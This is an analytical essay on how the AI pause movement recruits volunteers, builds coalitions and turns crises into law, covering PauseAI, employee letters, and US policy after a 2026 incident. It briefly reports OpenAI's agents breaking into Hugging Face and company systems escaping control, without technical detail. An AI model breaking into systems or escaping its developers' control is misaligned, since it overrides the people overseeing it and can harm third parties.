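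Local leaders then have to give newcomers something to do. Soon after Coxon resigned, the US House of Representatives began a seven-week recess. Congress was unlikely to pass a law before the new year, but many members would be back in their districts, where constituents could ask to meet them. PauseAI US had already made district meetings its top priority, according to one of its employees. A volunteer who has arranged one meeting can take three newcomers to the next.

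Someone must also have authority to decide what the whole campaign asks for. PauseAI's small executive team can decide this more quickly than a shifting group of 20. But under PauseAI's rules, important press requests go to one communications director, who could easily receive hundreds in a day. The team could agree beforehand which questions a chapter may answer alone and who takes over when the director is asleep.

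Financial reserves let leaders act on those decisions. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in June that PauseAI had four months of money left, so the surge came about a month before they expected the money to run out. An organisation in that position can hardly offer anyone a year's contract, even if hundreds of people are waiting to help. On the $300,000 budget, a six-month reserve would cost $150,000.

Finally, politicians and journalists tend to call people they have already heard of. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a meeting in Washington after Coxon resigned. Soares had arranged to see one member of Congress, but about six came by with urgent questions such as "How much time do we have?" Greg Casar was already worried about extinction after reading the book. Soares and his co-author had spent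 years making their case before lawmakers wanted to hear it.

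## Which allies can be brought together in time, and at what price?

Trade unions, churches and parents' groups already know the kind of legislators Soares spent years trying to reach, and they have members, money and places to meet. A campaign for a pause could grow much faster if some of them joined, but each would bring its own demands.

### When whole organisations join

According to *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, the sociologist Anthony Oberschall introduced the idea of bloc recruitment in the early 1970s, in which people who have already organised for another purpose join a movement together. Oberschall thought movements grow quickly this way, rather than by winning over isolated individuals. Members of a choir or a union branch already trust each other and know who can book a hall, so the movement doesn't have to build those relationships.

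If a campaign wants 1,000 people to write to their members of parliament and one stranger in 20 agrees, volunteers have to approach 20,000 people. If a union with 20,000 members endorses the campaign and one member in 20 responds to its email, the campaign gets its 1,000 letters after a few meetings with union officials. But an allied group can leave as quickly as it joined, and the campaign would lose all 1,000 writers at once.

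The Montgomery bus boycott shows how quickly a movement can bring allies together when they are already organised. On Thursday 1 December 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her seat to a white passenger. The Women's Political Council, a group of Black professional women who had already been considering a boycott, quickly handed out tens of thousands of leaflets. On Sunday, ministers urged their congregations to take part, and on Monday almost all Black passengers stayed off the buses. Churches then provided meeting halls, collected money and supplied vehicles for a car pool, which helped to keep the boycott going for 381 days.

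*Bringing the Crowd Back In* reports that churches, Black colleges and civic groups were very important channels for bloc recruitment into the civil rights movement, but that people also joined through family, friends and neighbours.

A campaign today may find fewer blocs to recruit. Purucker (2026) studied a chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America whose members had mostly joined one by one online. They were either committed activists or members only on paper, with no real middle group doing modest but useful work. A union's endorsement could also produce a long list of supporters who do nothing.

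In AI, bloc recruitment has barely begun. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which started in 2026, includes student groups and two unions with about 1,000 members each. Those unions have several times as many members as the London march had participants, but nobody has reported how many of them do anything for the coalition.

Large organisations can also be slow to decide. Many unions set policy at an annual conference, so a campaigner who misses the deadline for motions has to wait another year.

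### What each ally wants

| Potential ally | Main concern | Members | Political access | Demand it would probably support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | Jobs, pay and surveillance at work | Over 5 million in the unions of Britain's TUC; nearly 15 million in those of the American AFL-CIO | Strong, especially with Labour and the Democrats | A say before employers introduce AI; help for people who lose their jobs |
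| Religious bodies | Human dignity, work and war | About 1.4 billion Catholics alone | Wide, across parties and countries | Limits on autonomous weapons; perhaps a treaty |
| Parents and child-safety groups | Chatbots that harm children | Few formal members | Strong in most parties | Age limits, safety duties and liability |
| Artists | Companies copying their work and replacing them | About 160,000 in the American union SAG-AFTRA | Moderate, with famous supporters | Consent and payment for training data |
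| Data-centre opponents | Bills, water and noise | 843 American groups by mid-2026 | Strong locally, weaker nationally | Local bans and moratoriums |
| Conservative populists | The power of technology companies; children; jobs | Voters and audiences more than members | Strong with some Republicans | Liability; state AI laws; perhaps a ban on superintelligence |
| AI company employees | Losing control of AI in a race between companies | More than 1,300 signed a letter in 2026 | Close to company leaders and officials | Tools for slowing AI later |

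The last column is partly guesswork, because few of these organisations have taken a position on a pause. Some of their leaders have gone further than the table suggests. Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in a message for January 2024. In October 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a statement against developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories included religious leaders and major figures from the left and the right. They signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their organisations.

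Parents may have the quickest access to politicians, since few legislators want to be seen opposing child safety. In September 2025, parents whose teenage sons had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots testified to the US Senate. But a company could meet many of these parents' demands by keeping children off its chatbots, which would not slow its training of more capable models. Artists present a similar difficulty, because a company that paid illustrators for their work could carry on building superintelligence.

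Allies can also oppose each other, so the supporters of seven organisations can't simply be added together. Construction unions often support data centres because their members build them, so a campaign that joined residents in fighting a site might lose the unions' support. Conservative populists could bring Republican votes that the other groups can't, but working with them might put off allies on the left.

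### What the companies' own employees asked for

AI company employees are too few for a mass protest, but opponents can't easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology. On 28 July 2026, a group of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

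akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved on the first day, counted 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A count reproduced by Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough, because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

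The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text doesn't call for a pause. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but disagreed about using it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow the race if humanity is to survive. A colleague who signs as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to make sure no pause lasted forever.

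Nate Soares thought the wording was far too soft. He objected, for example, that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or machines replacing humanity. Zvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended the ambiguity as the way to get so many important people to sign. Both points seem right. The letter makes it harder to claim that only outsiders worry about the speed of AI, but a minister could fully honour its request by funding monitoring research while every company continued training.

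Signing was also fairly safe for employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies endorsed the letter. Signing an earlier letter, from February 2026, was riskier. In it, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies not to let the Pentagon use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, and TechRadar's later *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly 1,000. The Pentagon still punished Anthropic for refusing such uses, and OpenAI replaced it as the supplier of AI for the military's classified systems.

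The July signatories' testimony is therefore useful to a pause campaign, but they are not yet a bloc within it. Neither letter commits anyone to stopping work. The signatories would have much more power if they were prepared to do so together, because companies would struggle to replace their best researchers quickly.

### The London coalition

The London march of 28 February 2026 is the best-documented attempt to bring different critics of AI together. PauseAI UK worries mainly about future AI, while Pull the Plug worries more about the harm AI already does. Pull the Plug was founded by Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded Extinction Rebellion. *One Year of PauseAI UK* says the two groups were equally represented and calls the march a great success in uniting campaigners who had long been at odds.

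The groups kept separate sign-up pages and demands. PauseAI wanted the head of every AI company to support a pause "in principle", under which each company would stop if all the others did and independent auditors checked that they had. Pull the Plug wanted the government to set up citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts before deciding how to use AI, and to carry out the assemblies' decisions. Afterwards the coalition put both demands to the government under a shared call for safe AI under democratic control, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

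Maxime Fournes told the crowd at the march that they had different concerns, from safety and jobs to art, but had all concluded that AI development should slow down. The marchers also shared a distrust of large technology companies. Transformer reports that outside Meta's offices they shouted "no" when asked whether they trusted the companies with their jobs, data and children. One speaker, who had won a court case against Apple, hardly mentioned AI.

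Afterwards, each group described the march in terms of its own cause. PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest ever and said marchers had demanded support for a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. In the same press release, a Pull the Plug spokesperson complained that politicians were giving AI the power to change people's lives without asking them. Extinction Rebellion UK thought the march's message closely matched its own demands, including its call for citizens' assemblies. One of its volunteers wrote that marchers "were asking for a pause", but she meant time for the public to decide what to build.

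PauseAI wants development to stop until people know how to build powerful AI safely, whereas a pause for public debate could end as soon as a citizens' assembly voted to continue, even if the danger remained. The groups could march together for a pause without agreeing on when it should end, but they would have to agree on that before they could write a treaty together.

Some marchers on each side disliked what they heard from the other. The blogger sayyesdono, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, heard too much "doomer" talk that made AI sound powerful, and called it "the worst possible popular front". Another marcher, who had come because of the risk of extinction, thought the speeches were mostly a general left-wing attack on big technology companies and would probably avoid another joint march with that kind of group. This marcher recalled that in the discussion afterwards,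 everyone at another table could agree only that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp.

The coalition did reach new people. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the marchers asked about it hadn't followed it. The two groups' next London marches were separate, perhaps just because they wanted different dates. But the groups haven't yet shown they can keep a coalition together for longer than a day.

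### How much of the message to give up

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* sets out the case for giving up some control of the message. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues that safety campaigners can never match the AI industry's money and influence alone, so they need allies who have power of their own. He says hundreds of people will march about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres sooner than about extinction. McCoy calls these concerns symptoms of one disease, a small group of billionaires who answer to nobody. On this view, campaigners also have little to lose by giving these concerns room beside extinction, because in a 2025 poll by Seismic every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI.

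The policy commentator Anton Leicht thinks a movement that takes up everyone's complaints about AI would eventually stop campaigning on extinction risk, because politicians would pass its popular demands, such as rules on child safety, and consider AI dealt with. He regards expert credibility and the public's broad support for regulation as the safety campaigners' best assets, and worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

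McCoy's comparison with a disease only partly works. A publicly owned laboratory with no billionaires could also lose control of its AI, and laws that broke up the largest companies could leave more companies racing each other. Leicht's alternative also has a problem, because the public's vague support for regulation has so far given politicians little reason to pass strong rules.

They also disagree about what campaigners lack. If a good law is ready and needs only votes, a coalition can supply them, whatever each member's reasons. But if the necessary measures are so drastic that legislators must understand superintelligence before they will accept them, speeches about water use may take up time campaigners need to explain it. A pause seems closer to the second case, because a minister is unlikely to shut down an industry's most valuable work over a coalition's objections to chatbots in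 schools.

Campaigners who share their message also can't fully control who speaks for them. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer who favours a broad movement, to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he had said that burning down the companies' laboratories would be a proper reaction to the AI race. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down.

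PauseAI UK welcomes people who worry about automation or autonomous weapons, and uses those subjects to introduce the risk of extinction. But it won't weaken its main demand, and it considers its name a safeguard because nobody can join PauseAI without learning what it wants. The name may also make organisations that support strict rules but oppose a pause hesitate to appear alongside it.

The leaders of the Montgomery bus boycott first asked only for politer drivers, Black drivers on mainly Black routes and a fairer way of seating passengers within the segregated system. When the city refused, they backed a lawsuit against segregation itself, and won. The modest demands helped to unite people without preventing a stronger one later. But if the city had accepted them at once, the boycott might have ended with segregation still in place.

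### When everyone supports a liability law

PauseAI UK has also started assembling a coalition for an AI Liability Bill, which it considers the most useful AI law Britain could realistically pass soon. Liability makes a company pay for harm that its product causes. Parents could sue over a dangerous chatbot, and a company that expected such lawsuits would have a reason to test its systems more carefully. The law would do much less to reduce the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Even in a smaller disaster, a company can't pay more than it and its insurers have.

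In a hypothetical coalition, every supporter will write to Parliament for a measure their group backs, and Parliament acts only after 60,000 letters.

| Group | Supporters | Letters for a liability law | Letters for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety campaign | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Parents' group | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Trade union | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Artists' association | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
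| Total | 80,000 | 80,000 | 5,000 |

The coalition easily wins the liability law but falls far short of winning a pause. Without its allies, the safety campaign would not have won the liability law either. Joining could still hurt the campaign, because passing the liability law could make a pause less likely. The allies might be satisfied and stop campaigning, and ministers could answer every further demand by pointing to the new act.

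To see when this matters, give a pause a value of 100 and the liability law a value of *V*. Suppose that campaigning alone gives a 2% chance of a pause and a 10% chance of the liability law. With the coalition, the chance of the law rises to 60%, but the chance of a pause falls to 1.4% because some allies and politicians lose interest. Then

value of campaigning alone = 0.02 × 100 + 0.1 × *V* = 2 + 0.1*V*

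value of joining the coalition = 0.014 × 100 + 0.6 × *V* = 1.4 + 0.6*V*

Joining is better whenever *V* is more than 1.2, so on these numbers the liability law needs to be worth only a little over 1% of a pause. Someone who thinks that only a pause can prevent extinction might value the law at less than that and reasonably refuse to join. But if passing the law instead made a pause more likely, because the allies had learned to work together and legislators had become used to regulating AI, even that person should join.

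Some weak evidence suggests that small laws help advocates win stronger ones later. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI advocacy for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, looked briefly at historical cases and thought weak regulation had led to stronger regulation more often than not, although he also found cases where it had not. But the later laws sometimes took many years, and a campaign with a short timeline might get only one law.

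A coalition could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on what happens after a victory. The union and the parents' group might promise, for example, to give PauseAI a place at their next conferences whether or not the liability bill passes. They would be more likely to keep that promise if safety campaigners had also worked for something that mattered mainly to the union or the parents.

### What animal advocates might do

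Some possible allies, such as animal advocates, already belong to movements with urgent causes that transformative AI could affect. Advanced AI might make animal-free meat cheap enough to end factory farming, or it might help farms confine even more animals at lower cost.

Animal groups that believed transformative AI was near could ask AI companies to train their models to consider animals' interests. Dickens reports that some leading companies are already open to using tests of how their models treat animal welfare. A few specialists could do this work without a mass movement. Advocates could also work out which laws or habits would still protect animals after AI transformed farming, or put more money into campaigns that bring results within two or three years.

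Dickens thinks that extinction is probably the more important problem, but that money for animals and AI may still go further. He supposes an 80% chance that AI which follows human values will be good for animals, leaving a 20% chance that it won't be. Work on the subject receives less than 5% of the resources for AI safety. If the two problems were equally serious and tractable apart from that 20%, and each extra pound did less good as spending rose, then

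relative value of an extra pound = 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4

An extra pound would therefore do at least four times as much good if spent on work on animals and AI as on AI safety in general. This estimate depends heavily on assuming that the two problems are equally tractable. If work on animals and AI were only a tenth as likely to succeed, the pound would do less than half as much good there as in general AI safety. The calculation also compares two kinds of AI work, so a group can't use it to decide whether to stop campaigning for hens.

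For that, the group has to consider how much of its present work would survive. Suppose a law against cages would take five years to win and would then help hens for 25 years if farming continued as it is. If transformative AI arrived in ten years and made the law irrelevant, the hens would benefit for only five. With a 30% chance of that, the expected benefit is

0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 = 19 years

The law has lost about a quarter of its value, which is a weak reason to abandon a campaign that works. If the chance were 90%, the expected benefit would be only seven years, and moving money to AI would look far more sensible. So the advocates' choice depends on whose timeline they believe.

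Animal groups have practical reasons to hesitate as well. Their donors gave money for animals alive today, their staff know farming law rather than machine learning, and they can count the hens that leave cages but not the animals that a change in AI training might spare. Groups could limit the risk by assigning one or two people to AI and reviewing the decision each year.

It is less clear that animal advocates would campaign for a pause. A pause would give them time to influence how AI systems treat animals, but it could also delay technology that might empty factory farms. PauseAI would also have reason to be cautious, because farmers and some conservative allies might leave if the coalition took up animal welfare. The two movements could more easily share skills. Animal advocates have long experience of pressuring companies and training volunteers, and an organiser could teach PauseAI's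 chapters to do both without either movement changing its demands.

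## How can a sudden event be turned into law?

Even a campaign with members and allies needs a moment when politicians are willing to act, and da Rui and Fournes think that moment will almost certainly have to come from a sudden event. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By early December the United States had a voluntary accord, a task force and three serious bills on frontier AI, but no new federal law.

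### Why most shocks produce no law

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why a shock is rarely enough in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based mainly on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government. In his account, three things develop largely separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the public mood or the balance of power changes. When all three coincide, they open a policy window, a short period when a politically impossible decision becomes possible. Someone then has to connect the proposal to the problem before people lose interest.

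In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. About nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, but a Senate bill to expand them won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed the following April. There was a clear problem and a ready proposal, but too little political support in the Senate. By contrast, the Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because the Justice Department already had a list of powers it wanted. Many members of Congress had little time to read the act, which is a drawback of passing laws this way.

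Kingdon's account is useful as a checklist but, like Moyer's four roles, hard to test after the event. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) has a narrower scope. It compares how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland studied these as focusing events, which are sudden and uncommon, do harm or suggest that worse could follow, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. Earthquakes led to more discussion of how to prevent future damage than hurricanes did. Birkland argued that this was because scientists and engineers were already organised to press for earthquake policy, while hurricanes had no comparable group.

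This is better evidence that preparation matters, since the same Congress was reacting to fairly similar disasters. But discussion in Congress isn't law, and even when a shock leads to a law, it can take a while. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, but the Oil Pollution Act still didn't become law until 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989.

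In *This Is an Uprising* (2016), Mark and Paul Engler focus on participants rather than legislators. They describe a "moment of the whirlwind", a surge of participation far beyond a movement's usual base, which campaigners can sometimes help set off. They support this with histories of campaigns, such as the 1963 campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. These histories show that surges happen and that organised groups have used them, but like other collections of famous successes, they don't show how often groups prepared in vain.

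An invented example shows how much preparation could help. Suppose a shock has an 80% chance of convincing politicians that a problem is real, a 50% chance of finding a workable bill ready and a 20% chance of coming when the politics are favourable. If these are independent, then

chance of a law = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%

A campaign that ensured a bill was ready would double the chance of such a shock producing a law, from 8% to 16%, though most shocks would still produce none.

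### What followed the breach of Hugging Face

The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' role five days later. The breach was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow, so it largely fits Birkland's description. But the public learned about it in stages, and its full scale became clear only in late August.

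The government was already working on frontier AI before OpenAI's disclosure. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licences. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading AI companies on Tuesday 4 August. The meeting came only two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but it was also within days of the order's 60-day deadline.

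| Date in 2026 | Step | Binding on companies? | Already in progress before the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | White House meets companies about checking frontier models | No | Yes |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks | No, its own decision | No |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | No, its own decision | No |
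| September | California passes AI laws | Yes, once in force | Almost certainly |
| 14 September | News of a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models | No | Unclear |
| 25–28 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and reportedly shelves a release | No, its own decision | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | No sign of it |
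| 30 September | Official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Yes, the FTC can demand evidence | Reportedly |
| 4–15 October | Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force, which then adopts its charter | No | No sign of it |
| 19 November–4 December | Legislators release the SAFE and MONITOR proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act | Only if Congress passes them | FRONTIER was; the others appear newer |

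The companies' pauses came quickest, after their own systems had escaped control, but each company could decide when to resume. California's new laws bind companies, though the breach probably didn't prompt them, because legislators there normally have to introduce a bill by February to pass it that year. Legislators may have strengthened the laws after the breach.

The accord is one page long. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts this self-policing with the government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June.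 On that reading, the administration publicly responded to the summer's events by asking for less scrutiny than it had in June.

Other observers think the administration has more control than it admits. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's framework a de facto licensing system, though officials have not published it and outsiders don't know which models it covers. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models, and after that a company might well treat a voluntary check as compulsory.

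CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to "aim" for a board committee to meet by the end of January. That is faster than most laws, but a company that misses either date faces no set penalty.

The FTC investigation is harder to attribute to the breach. Baker Botts links the agency's increased pressure to the summer's incidents, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role. The task force is more clearly connected to the incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told companies to report incidents, and *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports the adoption of its charter. The task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities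 is due around February 2027.

### Three bills and a president who can veto them

The proposals in Congress changed a lot during the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December there were three main proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could stop dangerous models.

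Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. MONITOR would require approval before a release. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

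In Kingdon's terms, politicians now recognise the problem and have several proposals, but the politics remain unfavourable. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump resists anything that could hold the industry back. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if united. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. SAFE has one Republican sponsor so far, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who released its outline with two Democrats on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,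 2026).

A second shock that autumn led to binding action much faster. On 29 October, the New York Times reported that US officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive. Lau and colleagues record that the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips abroad, and restricted trade with Megaspeed a week later. Several chip bills already existed, and legislators also tried to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department didn't need a new law to issue its rule because it already had power over exports. Officials may also have been preparing the rule before the scandal.

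### What campaigners contributed

Nobody has shown that organised campaigners caused any step in the table. They may have helped make politicians take AI seriously, but the breach, the companies' own warnings and the approaching election also gave politicians reasons to do so.

By June, PauseAI had used the first version of its rapid-response system once, to message supporters about Claude Mythos when Anthropic released it in spring 2026. Da Rui and Fournes report that many volunteers found the message useful for understanding the issue and explaining it to people they knew. They report no resulting meetings with legislators or changes to a bill. The system informed supporters, but the test provides little evidence about whether PauseAI could use a policy window.

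The surge of volunteers also came at an awkward time. Most signed up in September, after Jacob Coxon's warning rather than after the breach, just as the House was about to go into recess. The Englers' whirlwind and Kingdon's window can come at different times, and a campaign has to keep its new volunteers active in between.

A few links between campaigners and legislation are plausible. SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities resemble what AI company employees asked for in their July letter, though its sponsors could have had the same idea independently. Nate Soares's book had already alarmed Representative Greg Casar when he introduced the House version of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bill would pause the development of systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the government had a review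 process in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Both versions are still in committee, so Casar's case shows at most that a campaigner influenced a sponsor.

Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI's February conference led Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, to suggest restricting development beyond certain levels of capability. This would have extended an existing code of practice, so it could have been faster than passing a new law. But it was only a suggestion, and the claim that the conference prompted it comes from the campaigners themselves.

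### How long AI laws take

Three earlier laws give some idea of *E* and *F*, the time for enactment and entry into force in the time budget.

| Law | Introduction to signature | Signature to effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 38 months, April 2021 to June 2024 | 8 months for the first bans; 14 for duties on general-purpose models; 42 to 50 for most duties on high-risk systems | 3.8 to 7.3 years |
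| New York's RAISE Act | 9.5 months, March to December 2025 | Just over 12 months, to January 2027 | 1.8 years |
| California's SB 53 | 9 months, January to September 2025 | 3 months, to January 2026 | 1 year |

After a movement wins a law, it may still have to wait for enforcement and defend the law's starting date. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine their developers until August 2026. Most of the EU's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical devices, were due in August 2026 and the rest a year later. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, the *National Law Review* reported in July.

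California looks fast partly because the table starts counting after the introduction of the state's first bill, SB 1047. Legislators introduced that bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Its less strict successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took almost two years to enact a law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes for another six months before signing it.

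Legislators can respond to a sudden event by amending a bill they are already negotiating, without having to start a new one. The EU's long negotiations over its AI Act made this possible. The 2021 proposal barely covered general-purpose models, but ChatGPT was released while legislators were still negotiating, and they added rules for such models before the act passed.

Hashim and colleagues think time is SAFE's biggest problem, because most of its measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it passed. If sponsors introduced it in January 2027 and Congress took as long as New York did, most of the act would apply from about spring 2029, but Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, so if AI advances that quickly, that clause may matter more than the rest of the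 bill.

### Faster routes than a new law

The fastest binding action of 2026 took less than a day. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic received an order at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days later, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

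So the government can withdraw a leading model from the market within hours under existing law. But the order only restricted who could use two finished models, and left Anthropic free to train the next one. It was also hard to scrutinise because, according to Anthropic, the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic also said the weakness officials had described was minor and present in other models. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* notes that the company was already suing over earlier federal action that it considered illegal retaliation. Both Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but through a clear and consistent process. Campaigners who welcome an arbitrary order may later see the government use the same power against a company or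 campaign they support.

| Route | Time to first effect | Durability | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | Hours | Until officials lift it or a court blocks it | Strong, but aimed at access by foreigners |
| Executive order | Immediate for agencies; 60 days for June's voluntary framework | Until a president revokes it | Strong over agencies, weak over companies without another law behind it |
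| Emergency powers | Days or weeks | Uncertain if companies sue | Strong if courts accept them |
| Company commitment | Days; about three months for the accord's auditors | Until the company changes its mind | Weak, mostly reputation |
| Court action | Days for a temporary order, often years for a judgment | A precedent can last decades | Strong, if a company has broken an existing law |
| New law | One to seven years in the three cases above | Until legislators repeal, weaken or postpone it | Strong if the regulator has staff and penalties |

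Executive orders are easy to reverse. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. Courts can also block the use of emergency powers. When President Truman seized the steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

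Voluntary commitments may become a little stronger with time. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that they can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign. Someone suing after an accident could argue that a developer without an outside auditor had been careless. But such a lawsuit comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

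Courts would also be central to the law that Anthropic wants. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft under which only the Commerce Department could act against a model, by asking a federal judge to halt it. The department would have to show a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused damage on that scale. Officials would have to persuade the judge that something much worse than the July breach was about to happen.

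A campaign could combine these routes, for example by seeking an emergency order that lasts six months while Congress considers a law. The order would give legislators time to act, and its end date would give them a deadline.

### What has to exist before the event

The AI companies had their proposals ready before the breach. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, records that OpenAI published one on 2 June, alongside a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Anthropic published the framework behind its own bill that month. Anyone with a proposal can use a policy window, and legislators in a hurry may choose the best-drafted text available. Campaigners who want stricter rules therefore need complete draft text too, with definitions, powers, penalties and starting dates. Putting the emergency powers in a separate short bill would help, because it could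 pass even if the larger one stalled.

The draft needs sponsors in both parties, because Democrats can't override a veto alone. It should also reach legislators who control a suitable committee. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were resisting a special House panel on AI to protect their own authority, so a bill could easily stall while committees argue over who handles it.

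Verification is harder to improvise than text. Take the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the Sanders and Casar bill, and suppose that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 10,000 chips, a company would reach the threshold in

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

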